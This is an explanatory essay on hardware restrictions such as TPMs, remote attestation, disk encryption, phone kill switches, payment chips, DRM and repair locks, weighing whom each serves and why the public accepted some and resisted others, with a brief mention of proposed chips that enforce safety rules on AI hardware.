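# Hardware Restrictions That Serve Owners or Third Parties, and Whether the Public Accepts Them

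## What makes a hardware restriction serve the owner or someone else?

A hardware restriction is a block built into a device, below its ordinary software, that stops someone from doing something with it. Phones, laptops, game consoles, cars and payment cards all contain such blocks. Some serve the device's owner, the person or organisation that holds title to it. An encrypted disk, for example, keeps a thief out under rules the owner can set or lift. Others, such as copy protection, apply even when the owner objects, for the benefit of a company, a state or the public. Buyers have mostly welcomed restrictions that serve owners and often fought those that serve third parties, though there are exceptions to both patterns.

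Researchers have proposed chips that would block unsafe AI actions. One proposal, provable contracts, uses secure hardware that permits an action only after checking it against a formal specification. Another, flexHEGs, uses sealed AI chips with a second processor that can verify or enforce rules about their use. Owners' willingness to buy such chips and leave the restrictions switched on probably depends partly on whether they think the restrictions serve them or someone else.

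The same chip can enforce restrictions that serve the owner and restrictions that serve someone else. Most Intel computers contain a small separate processor, the Converged Security and Management Engine, which Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security*. Intel gives each chip its own secret master key, from which the engine generates its other keys. Some of these serve a built-in Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and records which software the computer has started. Disk encryption can rely on the TPM, so that a thief who removes the drive from a stolen laptop gets only scrambled data. The same master key also supports digital rights management (DRM), technical measures that limit what buyers can do with copyrighted material. In this case the restriction is aimed at the laptop's owner,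 who might copy a rented film. Gehler and colleagues list content providers among the engine's "users", alongside corporate IT departments.

The two uses share the engine and its master key, but not the TPM. Matthew Garrett, a security developer quoted in OSnews' *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* (2025), knew of no streaming service that used TPMs and said the hardware that restricts viewers is in the graphics processor. The distinction is harder to see on Apple's machines. Netflix streams Ultra HD to a Mac only if it has an Apple processor or Apple's T2 security chip, and 9to5Mac's *4K Netflix streaming requires a T2 Mac* guessed that DRM was the likely reason. A component's name is therefore a poor guide to whom it serves. People have argued about what would be a better guide since the industry first set out to rebuild the PC around such hardware.

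### The four functions of trusted computing

The industry called its plan trusted computing. *Trusted Computing* (Hinde, 2004), a Purdue University thesis on the dispute, traces the plan to October 1999, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard founded an alliance to write a common standard. That alliance and its 2003 successor, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), specified the TPM. Microsoft's own, larger project, code-named Palladium, became public in July 2002, and angry protests followed.

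Seth Schoen wrote the critique *Trusted Computing* (2003) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. Schoen dismissed some popular fears, such as the fear that the new PCs would run only approved software, and granted that each of the plan's four functions could stop real attacks.

Memory curtaining uses hardware to prevent other programs from reading or altering a program's working memory. It blocks even the operating system, so an intruder who has taken over Windows still cannot reach the protected data. Microsoft (2003) compared the protected area to a bank vault.

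Secure input and output protects the path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen. It defeats keyloggers, which record typing, and screen-grabbers, which record the display. It also lets a program check that its input came from a person sitting at the machine rather than from another program.

Sealed storage addresses an old weakness of PCs, which kept the keys to private files on the same disk as the files. *A Trusted Open Platform* (2003), by Microsoft engineers, describes the mechanism. The system identifies a program by a cryptographic hash of its code, a short fingerprint that is quite different if even one bit of the code changes. When a program seals a secret, the hardware encrypts it together with the fingerprint of whichever program may read it later. When a program tries to read the secret, the hardware checks that the data is intact and comes from the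 same machine, then compares fingerprints and returns an error if they differ. In Schoen's example, a virus can still send someone's encrypted diary to strangers, but neither they nor a tampered copy of the diary software can open it.

Remote attestation lets other computers check the same fingerprints. The hardware combines a running program's fingerprint with a message from that program, signs the combination with a private key, and returns a report that the program can send to another computer. The recipient checks the signature to confirm that the report came from genuine hardware, then decides whether to deal with a machine running that software. The report does not indicate whether the software is good or bad.

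Of the four features, only attestation gives outsiders power over the machine. A film distributor could use all of them: curtaining to stop other programs copying the decoded film out of memory, secure output to defeat screen recording, and sealed storage to tie the file to one player. But without attestation, the distributor cannot tell before sending the film whether the program requesting it is the restrictive player or an ordinary one the owner has substituted. Schoen therefore called attestation the "linchpin" of DRM enforcement.

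Attestation takes away owners' ability to misreport what software they are running. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly refused browsers made by other companies, people set their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Customers of banks that "required" Internet Explorer could do the same. With attestation, an owner can decline to send a report on the software but cannot send a false one, and the site can turn away anyone who declines. The machine itself doesn't have to be locked, so the owner can still change the software but loses the service by doing so.

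### Does the design treat the owner as an attacker?

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of which attackers a design has to stop. Schoen's test is to see whether the owner is on the list. Attestation serves the owner when it reveals that a virus has altered the software behind the owner's back. It works against the owner when it reveals a deliberate change to someone who will penalise it. TCG's design did both equally well, since it reported the machine's state accurately in every case, and whether that helped the owner depended on whether the recipient wanted what the owner wanted. (Schoen's remedy, Owner Override, would have let an owner at the keyboard choose what the report said.)

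A year later, Schoen (2004) generalized the test in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* by asking whose security policy a system enforces, and against what sorts of attackers. Calling a restriction "security" doesn't show whom it serves, because anyone's wishes can become a security policy. For example, Apple had recently accused RealNetworks of using a hacker's tactics to get its music onto iPods. Apple saw this as a break-in, but an iPod owner who wanted the music would not have.

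Microsoft's defence rested on consent. Its *Technical FAQ* (Microsoft, 2003) defined DRM as enforcing policies that a user has accepted, even if the machine's owner later tries to subvert them. It also promised that its platform, which could support DRM, left owners "in complete control of their machines", since no policy would apply without their approval. Schoen thought this control was limited. He argued that a hobbyist who can drive a car anywhere but cannot modify it does not fully control it, and that an owner who needs a service that demands attestation is under heavy pressure to attest. The strength of Microsoft's defence depends on the market. Schoen allowed that competition might curb some abuses, and consent is more meaningful when customers can easily go elsewhere than when their files sit on a server that works only with one company's software.

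David Safford of IBM, speaking for himself in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), had already applied much the same test and reached the opposite conclusion. The early TPMs had to protect a user's keys and files from outside attack. They had no special defences against a person holding the chip, who could try to extract keys by measuring its power use or timing. IBM's version also sat on a small board that the owner could unplug. DRM needs far stronger tamper resistance because its designers do not trust the owner. Safford, who thought DRM "stupid", concluded that nobody had designed these chips for it.

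That is good evidence of what the designers intended, but weaker evidence of what other people could do with the result, since very few owners can read a key off a chip's power consumption. *Yes, Trusted Computing Is Used For DRM* (Dornan, 2006) reported that in February 2006 Lenovo showed a system that used the chips for DRM. Safford's engineering point has nonetheless held up fairly well. Garrett, posting as mjg59, argued that TPM-based protection for streamed films would be fragile and easy to circumvent, and would give the streaming companies nothing they lack. The film industry got its restrictions through other hardware. Schoen's test seems to work best on a particular use of a chip, because judging the whole chip means guessing at all its future uses.

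### Lockdown, certainty and the people who only use the device

A threat model does not specify who writes the rules. That question is the main subject of *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, a talk by the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2012). Doctorow fiercely opposes DRM but wants a TPM in his computer, provided that it works in the right mode.

When a computer starts, a small program called the bootloader loads the operating system. In what Doctorow calls lockdown mode, the TPM comes with a list of accepted signing keys, and a bootloader that isn't signed with one of them will not run. In certainty mode, the owner makes the list, the TPM reports who signed the software it finds, and the owner decides what to run. Both modes use much the same cryptography. Doctorow likened lockdown to Apple's iOS, which ran only code that Apple had approved. He described the Android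 of 2012 as freedom without certainty, because owners could run anything they liked but could not check, before the machine started, whether the code was what they thought it was.

As Safford pointed out, a TPM only answers requests and cannot stop software from running, so a lockdown needs other parts as well. Intel's engine includes one such part, Boot Guard, which checks a computer's startup code against a key and policy that the manufacturer stores in fuses on the chip before the machine ships. Gehler and colleagues present this as assurance for the user that the startup code is authentic. It does provide that assurance against malware, but the owner had no say in choosing the key.

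Doctorow then asked what would follow if owners won the right to control their computers. More and more people use machines that belong to someone else, and a restriction can serve the owner of such a machine while binding its user. Employers, for example, routinely install their own keys on staff phones and laptops, which lets them read traffic that employees believe is private, including messages to a doctor, a bank or a union. Hardly anyone objects, he observed, because the device is company property. Schoen's test does not help these employees, because Schoen expressly wanted a corporation, as owner, to keep its power over what employees run.

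Doctorow could offer only a partial fix, in which an internet café's computer might freeze and encrypt the café owner's system while a customer starts their own, so that neither can spy on the other. He also admitted that protecting users has a drawback. A company may be willing to lease robotic legs to a poor customer only if it can repossess them remotely, so removing that power could leave the customer without them.

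Some cloud hardware now protects users from its owner. The customer's data sits on the cloud company's machines, but under a technique called confidential computing, the processor shields the data and attests to the customer what software is handling it. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* (2021), from Microsoft, describes rival firms pooling data on such machines with technical guarantees about how it is used. Microsoft now sells attestation as a standard service, according to *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026). By Schoen's test, this hardware treats the owner as a potential attacker, but cloud companies buy it because customers will pay for a cloud they don't have to trust as completely.

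### Three questions for sorting restrictions

Schoen's test concerns the target of a restriction, and Doctorow's two modes concern control over it. The cloud case turns on something else, namely who benefits. Put as questions, these sort most cases:

- Whom does the device block? It may be an outsider such as a thief, a user who does not own the device, or the owner.
- Who can change the rule? This matters for rules that do not exist yet. Schoen passes on a warning from the security researcher Lucky Green that a program could take orders from a remotely updated list of banned documents and stop displaying them. A mild rule in someone else's hands can become a harsh one after the sale.
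- Who gains? Often more than one party does, and the shares are rarely equal.

A hardware restriction serves the owner if it blocks other people under rules the owner can set or lift. It serves a third party if it stays in force against the owner's wishes for someone else's benefit. The third party may be a business, such as a publisher or manufacturer, or the public, such as other people on the road.

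Critics who dislike both kinds of restriction give some reason to expect that the two will be received differently. Doctorow opposed government-certified firmware locks even for self-driving cars, arguing that determined attackers would break them and that the same rule would soon spread to PCs. He found aircraft and nuclear reactors "much trickier", since regulators already inspect them so closely that one more control might stay confined to them. He also saw a case for smart meters that turn down a household's thermostat at peak hours. They let the grid burn less coal and work best if the household cannot override them, though a criminal or a government could use the same power to cut off heating in a storm. EFF's *WEI? I'm a frayed knot* (2023) rejects attestation for the open web but says it might be acceptable for voting machines.

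These views come from a few committed campaigners, so they show only that the split is worth testing on everybody else. Claims that a restriction serves the public also need checking case by case, because companies have an incentive to describe a commercial lock as a general benefit. EFF made this complaint about Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 Google proposal that would have let websites demand attestations from browsers. Google's engineers listed gains for device owners, such as fewer bots and less fraud. EFF argued that most of the gain would go to commercial services, and that users would benefit only if those services spent the extra profit on them.

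The three questions can have very different answers for different uses of attestation. Suppose a human-rights worker fears government spyware and sends an attestation from their laptop to a technician they trust, a use that EFF also accepts. This use serves the owner on all three questions, because the attestation exposes an intruder, the worker decides who receives it, and the worker benefits.

Google's reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, an experimental scheme from 2026, mainly serves parties other than the phone's owner. It produces an attestation about an Android phone, and EFF's *Google's New Remote Attestation Scheme is As Bad As Its Old One* (2026) warns that apps and websites will use it to turn away people who have replaced Google's software with an independent version. The scheme blocks the owner, while Google and the services set the terms and get most of the benefit, although ordinary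 visitors might meet fewer bots. Phone owners had the same worry about the 2023 proposal, which Google abandoned after a public outcry. In the developers' discussion thread, *Intent to Prototype* (2023), one person with a rooted phone (meaning its owner has taken full control of its software) objected that they could be locked out despite being "a legitimate user".

Online games are a mixed case. To stop cheating, a publisher can admit only players whose computers attest that they are running an unmodified copy of the game. Like the Google scheme, this restricts the computer's owner under a rule that the publisher controls. But honest players gain a fair match, and Schoen expected most players to endorse that goal readily. The publisher may also gain by shutting out rival software. Schoen's example of Netrek, an old open-source game, helps distinguish the two motives. Its developers wanted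 outsiders to write compatible versions, but they still had servers check for approved copies, using software alone, because cheating spoiled the game. Players could read all of Netrek's source code, but they could join a match with a version built from it only if someone had approved that version first.

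## Why did people accept disk encryption, anti-theft locks and payment chips?

People accepted disk encryption, anti-theft locks and payment chips largely because these block thieves while letting owners log in, make calls and pay for groceries much as before. Manufacturers, banks and legislators were also mostly responsible for spreading them, so few people had to decide whether they wanted one. This makes it hard to tell whether people approved of these restrictions or just didn't notice them.

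### Disk encryption came switched on

Disk encryption scrambles everything on a drive with one key, so most of the design effort goes into guarding that key. In BitLocker, the version built into Microsoft's Windows, the TPM chip usually releases the key only if the startup software matches the chip's record of the computer's normal startup software. The owner then sees an ordinary login screen. If the software doesn't match, the drive stays locked until someone types in a 48-digit recovery key. Tampering can cause a mismatch, but so can a new motherboard or a firmware update.

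BitLocker began in 2007 as an option in the pricier editions of Windows Vista that someone had to turn on. From 2013, Windows 8.1 automatically turned on a simpler version on suitable machines once the owner signed in with a Microsoft account. In 2024 Microsoft loosened the hardware requirements, so many more new PCs qualified. Phones also moved toward encryption by default. In 2014 Apple extended passcode-based encryption to most of the data on an iPhone and said it could no longer extract that data from a locked phone. A year later Google began requiring default encryption on most new Android phones.

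When Windows encrypts a disk automatically, it also uploads a copy of the recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account, or to the employer's systems if it is a work laptop. Owners can turn the encryption off or keep the only copy of the key, but they have to know they have that choice. By the three questions, this restriction serves the owner almost entirely, except that Microsoft also holds a key.

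### Activation Lock and the kill-switch laws

Encryption protects the data on a stolen phone, but a thief can still sell the phone. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced with iOS 7 in September 2013, was meant to remove that resale value. When an owner turns on Find My iPhone, Apple's servers link the phone to the owner's Apple account. Even if a thief erases the phone, it has to contact Apple before it will work again, and Apple's servers won't activate it without the account password. The owner can remove the lock by signing out of the account, and Apple can also remove it because the record is on its servers.

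The anti-theft lock went from optional to default to legally required in about two years. In June 2014, owners still had to opt in to these locks, known as kill switches, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). Activation Lock became a default that autumn with the iPhone 6, according to Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015). Samsung had put a similar lock on a few models in 2013, but most Android phones still had none in mid-2015.

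Minnesota passed the first kill-switch law in May 2014, but its text did not require a kill switch, as MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) pointed out. The version in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025) still requires only that new smartphones come with "preloaded antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, at no cost to the buyer. A phone with access to a free security app would probably comply.

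California's law had more force. It required manufacturers to include a lock but left the owner in charge of it. According to Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), phones made from July 2015 and sold new in the state must include a lock that can make their essential features unusable to an unauthorised person, and must prompt the owner to enable it during setup. The governor signed the law on 25 August 2014, according to Plural Policy's *Smartphones* (2014), and the lock had to survive a hard reset, which restores factory settings. A draft of the bill on the legislation site LegiPlex stated that consumers should be able to disable the protection.

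Most objections in California were about whether owners would keep control of the switch. EFF opposed the bill, partly because it feared that police or others could use the switch to disable phones. The final law applied existing rules on court orders to any government request to cut off service this way. Apple and several rivals had already agreed voluntarily, in April 2014, to put remote wiping and reactivation locks on phones sold after July 2015.

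### Did the locks reduce theft?

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, announced the first results in June 2014, and MacRumors reported them in *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft in Three Major Cities*. The news agency AFP reported a second set in February 2015, in *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015). WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) adds the starting date for New York's second set.

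| City | Announced June 2014 | Announced February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | iPhone robberies down 19% and grand larcenies involving iPhones down 29%, January–May 2014 against the same months of 2013 | All phone robberies down 16% and iPhone robberies down 25% since September 2013 |
| San Francisco | iPhone robberies down 38% after Activation Lock arrived; no comparison period stated | All phone robberies down 27% and iPhone robberies down 40% in 2014 |
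| London | iPhone thefts down 24% after Activation Lock arrived; no comparison period stated | Reports of smartphones stolen from people down 40% in 2014; monthly phone thefts half their September 2013 level |

Schneiderman also said that thefts of Samsung products had risen, and he concluded that criminals had learned to choose phones that lacked kill switches. WBUR gave no figure for the rise.

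Police counts from before and after the lock's introduction are weak evidence of its effect, because other things, such as policing or the resale price of phones, may have changed in the same months. Schneiderman, San Francisco's district attorney George Gascón and London's mayor Boris Johnson, who announced the results, also jointly chaired the initiative that had pressed manufacturers to adopt the technology. National estimates aren't much firmer. Consumer Reports estimated that there were 3.1 million phone thefts in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, but it changed its survey method slightly between the two estimates.

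In both American cities, iPhone robberies fell further than phone robberies as a whole, as one would expect if the lock worked. But if thieves moved from iPhones to Samsungs, that gap overstates the benefit, because some robberies were shifted to other victims rather than prevented. The timing also complicates the evidence somewhat, since San Francisco reported its 38% fall while the lock was still optional. Most owners may have already turned it on, thieves may have avoided all iPhones because they couldn't tell which ones were locked, or something else may have been reducing robberies.

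Cars provide a better test. An electronic engine immobiliser blocks a car's circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, which prevents hot-wiring. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used that rule as a natural experiment. Whether a car had the device depended on when the factory built it rather than on how worried its owner was about theft. They followed 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Because different models got the device in different years, they could separate its effect from the effects of a car's age and model and the general trend in theft.

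Cars with a standard immobiliser were 72% less likely to be stolen. Some of that theft shifted to older cars without the device, which were stolen about 26% more often once protected cars were on the market, though this estimate is imprecise. The net fall in theft was a little under half, but the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowered that estimate to 40%. *Engine Immobilizers (Australia)*, from the US government evidence review CrimeSolutions, also rates the devices effective.

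This makes it more believable that phone locks prevented some theft, and it supports Schneiderman's suspicion about Samsungs. It doesn't show how much phone theft the locks prevented. A stolen phone can be posted abroad or broken up for parts, and its lock can be attacked with software. Car thieves took about ten years to work out how to reprogram the immobiliser.

London's later record suggests that phone thieves adapted too. According to the 2015 announcement, thefts had halved, leaving 20,000 fewer victims a year, which implies about 40,000 a year beforehand. Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*, which carries a Sky News report, gives a count of 587,498 phones stolen in London between 2017 and February 2024. That is about 82,000 a year, during a period when Activation Lock was standard on new iPhones. The counts may use different definitions,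 but it is hard to read them as evidence that the lock achieved a lasting reduction in theft.

Thefts have since fallen. Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025. From January to August 2026 there were 39,793, against 49,136 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 19%. (The "four-year low" refers only to the month of August, and August 2022 was lower still.)

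Apple's part in this is uncertain. Thieves had been using illicit software to reset stolen iPhones and sell them abroad as new, and 9to5Mac reported in June 2026 that Apple had used police data to help block it. London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that the "vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks had not been reset. The Metropolitan Police's announcement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, claimed this only for "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample. The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026) presented an 18% fall over the year to May 2026 as a fall in iPhone theft, but the police figure covers phones of every make.

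Thefts were also falling in 2025, before Apple's change. Police had brought in drones, fast e-bikes and live facial recognition, and the mayor had doubled the number of officers in the West End. Thieves seem to be adapting again. Police say some now pose as trusted organisations, or make threats, to get the passwords that unlock a stolen phone.

### Payment chips changed who pays for fraud

The chip on a payment card is a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that holds payment or identity keys. The magnetic stripe it replaced carries the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working card. With a chip, the terminal sends the amount and an unpredictable number, and the chip computes a one-time code from them using a secret key that the bank put there. The bank, which can derive the same key, checks the code before approving the payment. Someone who records the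 exchange cannot use it to pay for another purchase in a shop. In many countries the customer also enters a PIN, which makes a stolen card harder to use.

Cardholders cannot read or change the key in a payment card's chip. They usually don't own the card either, because most card agreements say it remains the bank's property. The chip therefore serves its owner, but that owner is the bank, not the customer who uses the card.

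Customers had little say in the switch to chip cards. Banks posted them new cards, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard pushed banks and shops to adopt the chip by changing who paid for fraud. Until 1 October 2015, when a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the bank that had issued the real card usually took the loss. From then on, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip. If a criminal copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop with an old terminal, the shop's side paid. Britain had made a similar change in 2005.

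American cardholders had little money at stake, since federal law already capped their liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. Their main benefit from the chip was fewer disputes and replacement cards. Shops had to buy new terminals or absorb the fraud losses, and some resisted. In 2016 a Florida supermarket company led a class action against the card networks over the shift.

British cardholders could also lose out. Banks sometimes treated a correct PIN as a sign that the customer had made the payment or been careless with the number. In 2010, Steven Murdoch and colleagues at Cambridge University showed that a thief could place a device between a stolen card and the terminal and pay without knowing the PIN, while the terminal recorded that the PIN had been correct. A chip that reduces fraud overall can still make it harder for customers to dispute a payment if the bank trusts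 its records too much.

With phone payments, the phone's maker also has an interest in the restriction. In an iPhone, the secure element stores a substitute card number and produces a one-time code after the owner approves a payment with a face, a fingerprint or a passcode. The shop never receives the real card number, which protects the owner. But for years Apple also kept rival wallets from using the phone's tap-to-pay hardware, while collecting fees from banks. In 2024 it promised the European Commission that it would give competitors access. Protecting owners from thieves did not obviously require excluding rival wallets, so an owner could welcome the protection and still object to the exclusion.

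### Approval or not noticing?

The clearest sign of active approval is a May 2026 poll of 1,109 British adults, in which 83% supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones. The Metropolitan Police published the result while asking the government to prepare minimum technical standards for phones. Blocking stolen phones is an easy proposal to support, though, because the block would apply to phones that thieves already have.

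People's behaviour suggests much weaker demand, although drivers didn't object to the immobiliser. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a 2005 Dutch survey in which almost 90% of car owners had added no security device beyond what came with the car. Of the cars on sale in 2012 that were built before immobilisers became standard, at most 10% had one. In the United States, which didn't require them, about a third of cars had an immobiliser twenty years after the device appeared, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands.

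Many car owners did not know they had an immobiliser. A British survey for 2006–07 implied that 46% of cars had one, when the true share was at least 70%. Owners have no reason to think about an immobiliser if the car starts every time they turn the key.

Disk encryption probably attracts just as little attention. Only 46% of the Americans whom Consumer Reports surveyed locked their phone's screen with a four-digit PIN or something stronger, and encryption does little for a phone that anyone can open. Customers did notice payment chips, because they had to insert the card and wait, but the bank had already decided to use them.

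Many people would no doubt have agreed to these devices if asked. But owners who have never thought about a restriction haven't weighed its drawbacks, and may feel differently when it blocks them. Apple took that risk on a small scale in 2026, when its iOS 26.4 update turned on Stolen Device Protection by default, according to the news site GMX. The feature delays changes to passwords and other security settings when the phone is away from familiar places, because some thieves watch owners type their passcodes before grabbing the phone. The delay also applies to owners who need to change a password while travelling.

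### What the devices cost owners

These devices have drawbacks for owners, though small ones for most people, so a lack of drawbacks cannot explain the whole contrast with copy protection. An immobiliser adds about €50 to the price of a car, and according to *The engine immobiliser*, manufacturers have to fit 34 cars to prevent one theft. That comes to €1,700 per theft prevented, which is good value for society, but most of the people paying would never have lost a car. Drivers of older cars had no protection and suffered somewhat more theft.

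Activation Lock causes the most trouble for people who buy used phones. The lock is tied to an Apple account rather than to legal ownership, so if a seller forgets to sign out, or has died, the buyer can own the phone outright but be unable to use it without the seller's password. Apple will unlock a phone for someone with proof of purchase, but recyclers rarely have that for donated phones, so working phones end up as scrap or parts. For a few years buyers could check a phone's lock status on an Apple web page, but Apple removed the page in 2017.

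Legislators gave second-hand buyers little help. California's law does not cover resold phones. Minnesota's made selling more awkward by barring retailers from paying cash for used devices, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*. Both choices make sense if the aim is to stop theft, since retailers can't easily tell a thief from an honest seller. But they still burden honest owners, mostly those who buy and sell cheap phones.

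Disk encryption can do more damage, because owners who lose the recovery key can lose their data. In July 2024 a Windows security update sent some computers to the BitLocker recovery screen, though nobody had tampered with them. Later that month a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines, and technicians often needed a recovery key before they could repair an encrypted one. An owner with a recent backup can restore most of the data without the key, but only 33% of the phone owners in the Consumer Reports survey backed up their data to a computer or an online service.

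Sometimes the lock protects a user against the owner. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The county, which employed him and owned the phone, consented to the search, but only he had known the passcode, and he was dead. Apple refused to write software to get around the lock, arguing that this would endanger every other iPhone owner. The FBI eventually paid someone else to break in.

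A vendor can prevent many of these lockouts by keeping a copy of the recovery key, which is a large part of why Microsoft does so. But anyone with a copy can also unlock the disk without the owner's agreement, and a court can order Microsoft to hand over any recovery key it has. Owners can avoid this by storing the key themselves, but then nobody can help them if they lose it.

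## Why did people resist copy protection and vendor lock-in?

People resisted copy protection and vendor lock-in mainly when these stopped them from doing things they were used to doing with their own property, such as lending an album, buying cheap ink or fixing a tractor in the field. A lock on tractor parts can delay a harvest, whereas an immobiliser doesn't get in the way of a car's owner. But hundreds of millions of people subscribe to protected streaming services or own phones and game consoles that run only approved software, and most seem untroubled by it.

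### How the locks work

A copy-protected song or film arrives encrypted. Before playing it, the player typically gets a licence from the seller's server. The licence contains the decryption key and rules about which machines may play the file and for how long, and the server encrypts it so that only that player can read it. Film services often also require the hardware to encrypt the picture it sends to the screen, so that nobody can record it from the cable. A skilled owner might still extract the key from the player, and the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) penalises people who supply tools for doing that.

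The seller's rules determine what buyers lose. According to *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014), someone who bought a song from Apple's iTunes Store in 2003 could put it on any iPod in the household but had more trouble moving it to another computer. Songs for one company's players, such as Microsoft's Zune, would not play on another's and could become permanently unplayable if the seller closed the service. Software on some Sony computers of the time let people copy a song to an external device three times, but they then had to "check in" a copy before making another. MIT Technology Review's *You Bought It. Who Controls It?* (2003) pointed out that the software made it hard to duplicate any CD, even one of music the computer's owner had written and recorded.

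Printer makers put a chip on their ink cartridges. In the stricter designs, the printer checks the chip's secret key, much as a bank checks a payment card's. If the check fails, the printer shows an error and won't print, even if the ink is good. The maker can also tighten the check after the sale through a firmware update. In September 2016, many HP printers began rejecting rival cartridges that had worked until then. HP apologised for not explaining the feature better and offered an update that removed it from the affected printers, but kept similar checks in later models. Owners lose access to cheaper ink, and those who have stocked up on rival cartridges may have to throw them away.

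Phones and tractors can reject parts through parts pairing, in which the device's software checks each part's unique identifier against a record of the parts that belong there. Engadget's *Oregon's new Right to Repair bill targets anti-repair practices* describes an owner who replaces an iPhone battery with an identical one from the same model and gets a message that the phone can't verify it. *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies*, by the repair company iFixit, reports that people who replaced their own iPhone screens used to lose automatic brightness and True Tone, which adjusts the display's colours to the light in the room.

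Vendor lock-in has more serious consequences on a tractor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and five states sued the tractor maker Deere over its repair restrictions. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how these worked. A large Deere tractor or combine harvester can have more than 20 small computers that control its functions. Anyone who replaces one of them, or some of the connected sensors and valves, has to install a matching software file from Deere's server. Only the full version of Deere's repair program could do this, and Deere supplied that version only to its dealers. A group of owners alleged in *Lloyd Family Farms v. Deere* (2022) that a farmer could therefore fit a new transmission correctly and still have a tractor that would not run until Deere's software approved the part.

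Dealers charged roughly $130 to $200 an hour in 2024, and independent mechanics almost always charged much less. Farmers also lost time, which matters a lot when the weather leaves only a few days to plant or harvest.

### What owners objected to

The most immediate complaint was that restrictions stopped buyers from using products as they wished, and companies that sold protected goods sometimes agreed. Barney Wragg, who ran digital operations at the record company EMI, told Zhang that DRM made it "cumbersome for consumers to use music the way they would like" and never stopped flagrant piracy. Pirates got files without the restrictions, so it was honest buyers who had to live with them.

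Vendor lock-in also costs owners money, even those who would never do their own repairs. The FTC quoted a Deere executive as saying that once a machine was in the dealer's shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine". Deere sold farmers a cut-down repair program for $3,160 in the first year. One employee wrote that nearly all customers would find this too expensive, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that carmakers' software causes similar trouble on a larger scale. In its survey of independent shops, 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year for lack of software tools. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly all campaign for repair rights, so the exact share may be off, but the problem matches what the FTC described on farms.

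Privacy was another reason for resistance, because a seller that checks licences can learn what people play or read. In 2014 readers discovered that Adobe's e-book program was sending the company unencrypted records of the books they had opened and the pages they had read. Adobe said it needed the data to check licences.

Some hardware restrictions protect owners. Thieves break up stolen phones for parts, and in 2024 Apple extended Activation Lock to components such as batteries and cameras, so that an iPhone restricts the use of a part taken from a locked phone. HP's security argument is weaker. Its chief executive, Enrique Lores, argued in January 2024 that a rival cartridge could carry a virus into the printer and on to the owner's network, but HP knew of no such attack outside a laboratory. Restrictions can also create security holes. A 2016 update to the game *Street Fighter V*, meant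 to stop players tampering with it, installed a component that any other program on the PC could use to take full control of the machine. Capcom, the publisher, withdrew it within days. Owners who block printer updates to keep using cheap ink also miss security fixes.

Some people object on principle because they believe buyers should control what they have bought. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist quoted in MIT Technology Review, called this the "freedom to tinker", meaning the freedom to understand, discuss, repair and modify one's own devices. Schoen's complaint about computers that treat their owners as adversaries is another objection of this kind. A discount or a more convenient player would answer most of the other objections but not this one. It is probably the least common objection, since most people never want to modify their devices.

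### Did copy protection cost sales?

According to MIT Technology Review, early PC software came with elaborate copy protection, and by the 1990s customer resistance had confined it to niche products such as design programs. The magazine gave no figures, but two later studies measured how DRM affected sales of music and games.

EMI dropped DRM from its whole catalogue in April 2007, to the surprise of the other three major record companies, which did not fully follow until April 2009. Zhang used the two years in between as a natural experiment. Using a sample of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, Zhang compared how online sales of EMI's albums and the other companies' albums changed after EMI's decision. Zhang controlled for fixed differences between albums and for changes over time that affected all of them, and used each album's sales in physical shops to account for changes in its popularity.

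Online sales of EMI's albums rose by about 10% relative to other labels' albums. Estimates with fewer control variables ranged from 8% to 13%. Sales of lower-selling albums rose by about 30%, while sales of top sellers did not rise.

DRM had been reducing EMI's sales, but that 10% probably came mostly from people who hadn't discovered the music before, not from buyers who had been staying away in protest. Some EMI artists had also released albums with other companies, and Zhang found that the lower-selling ones among those albums sold better too after EMI's change, even though they still had DRM. This was probably because friends could now share EMI songs, and people who discovered an obscure artist this way bought more of that artist's music.

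DRM may also backfire by increasing piracy. *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011), by Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai, presents a mathematical model of a market where DRM makes copying harder but also makes the legal product worse for honest customers. In the model, removing DRM reduces piracy under some conditions. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

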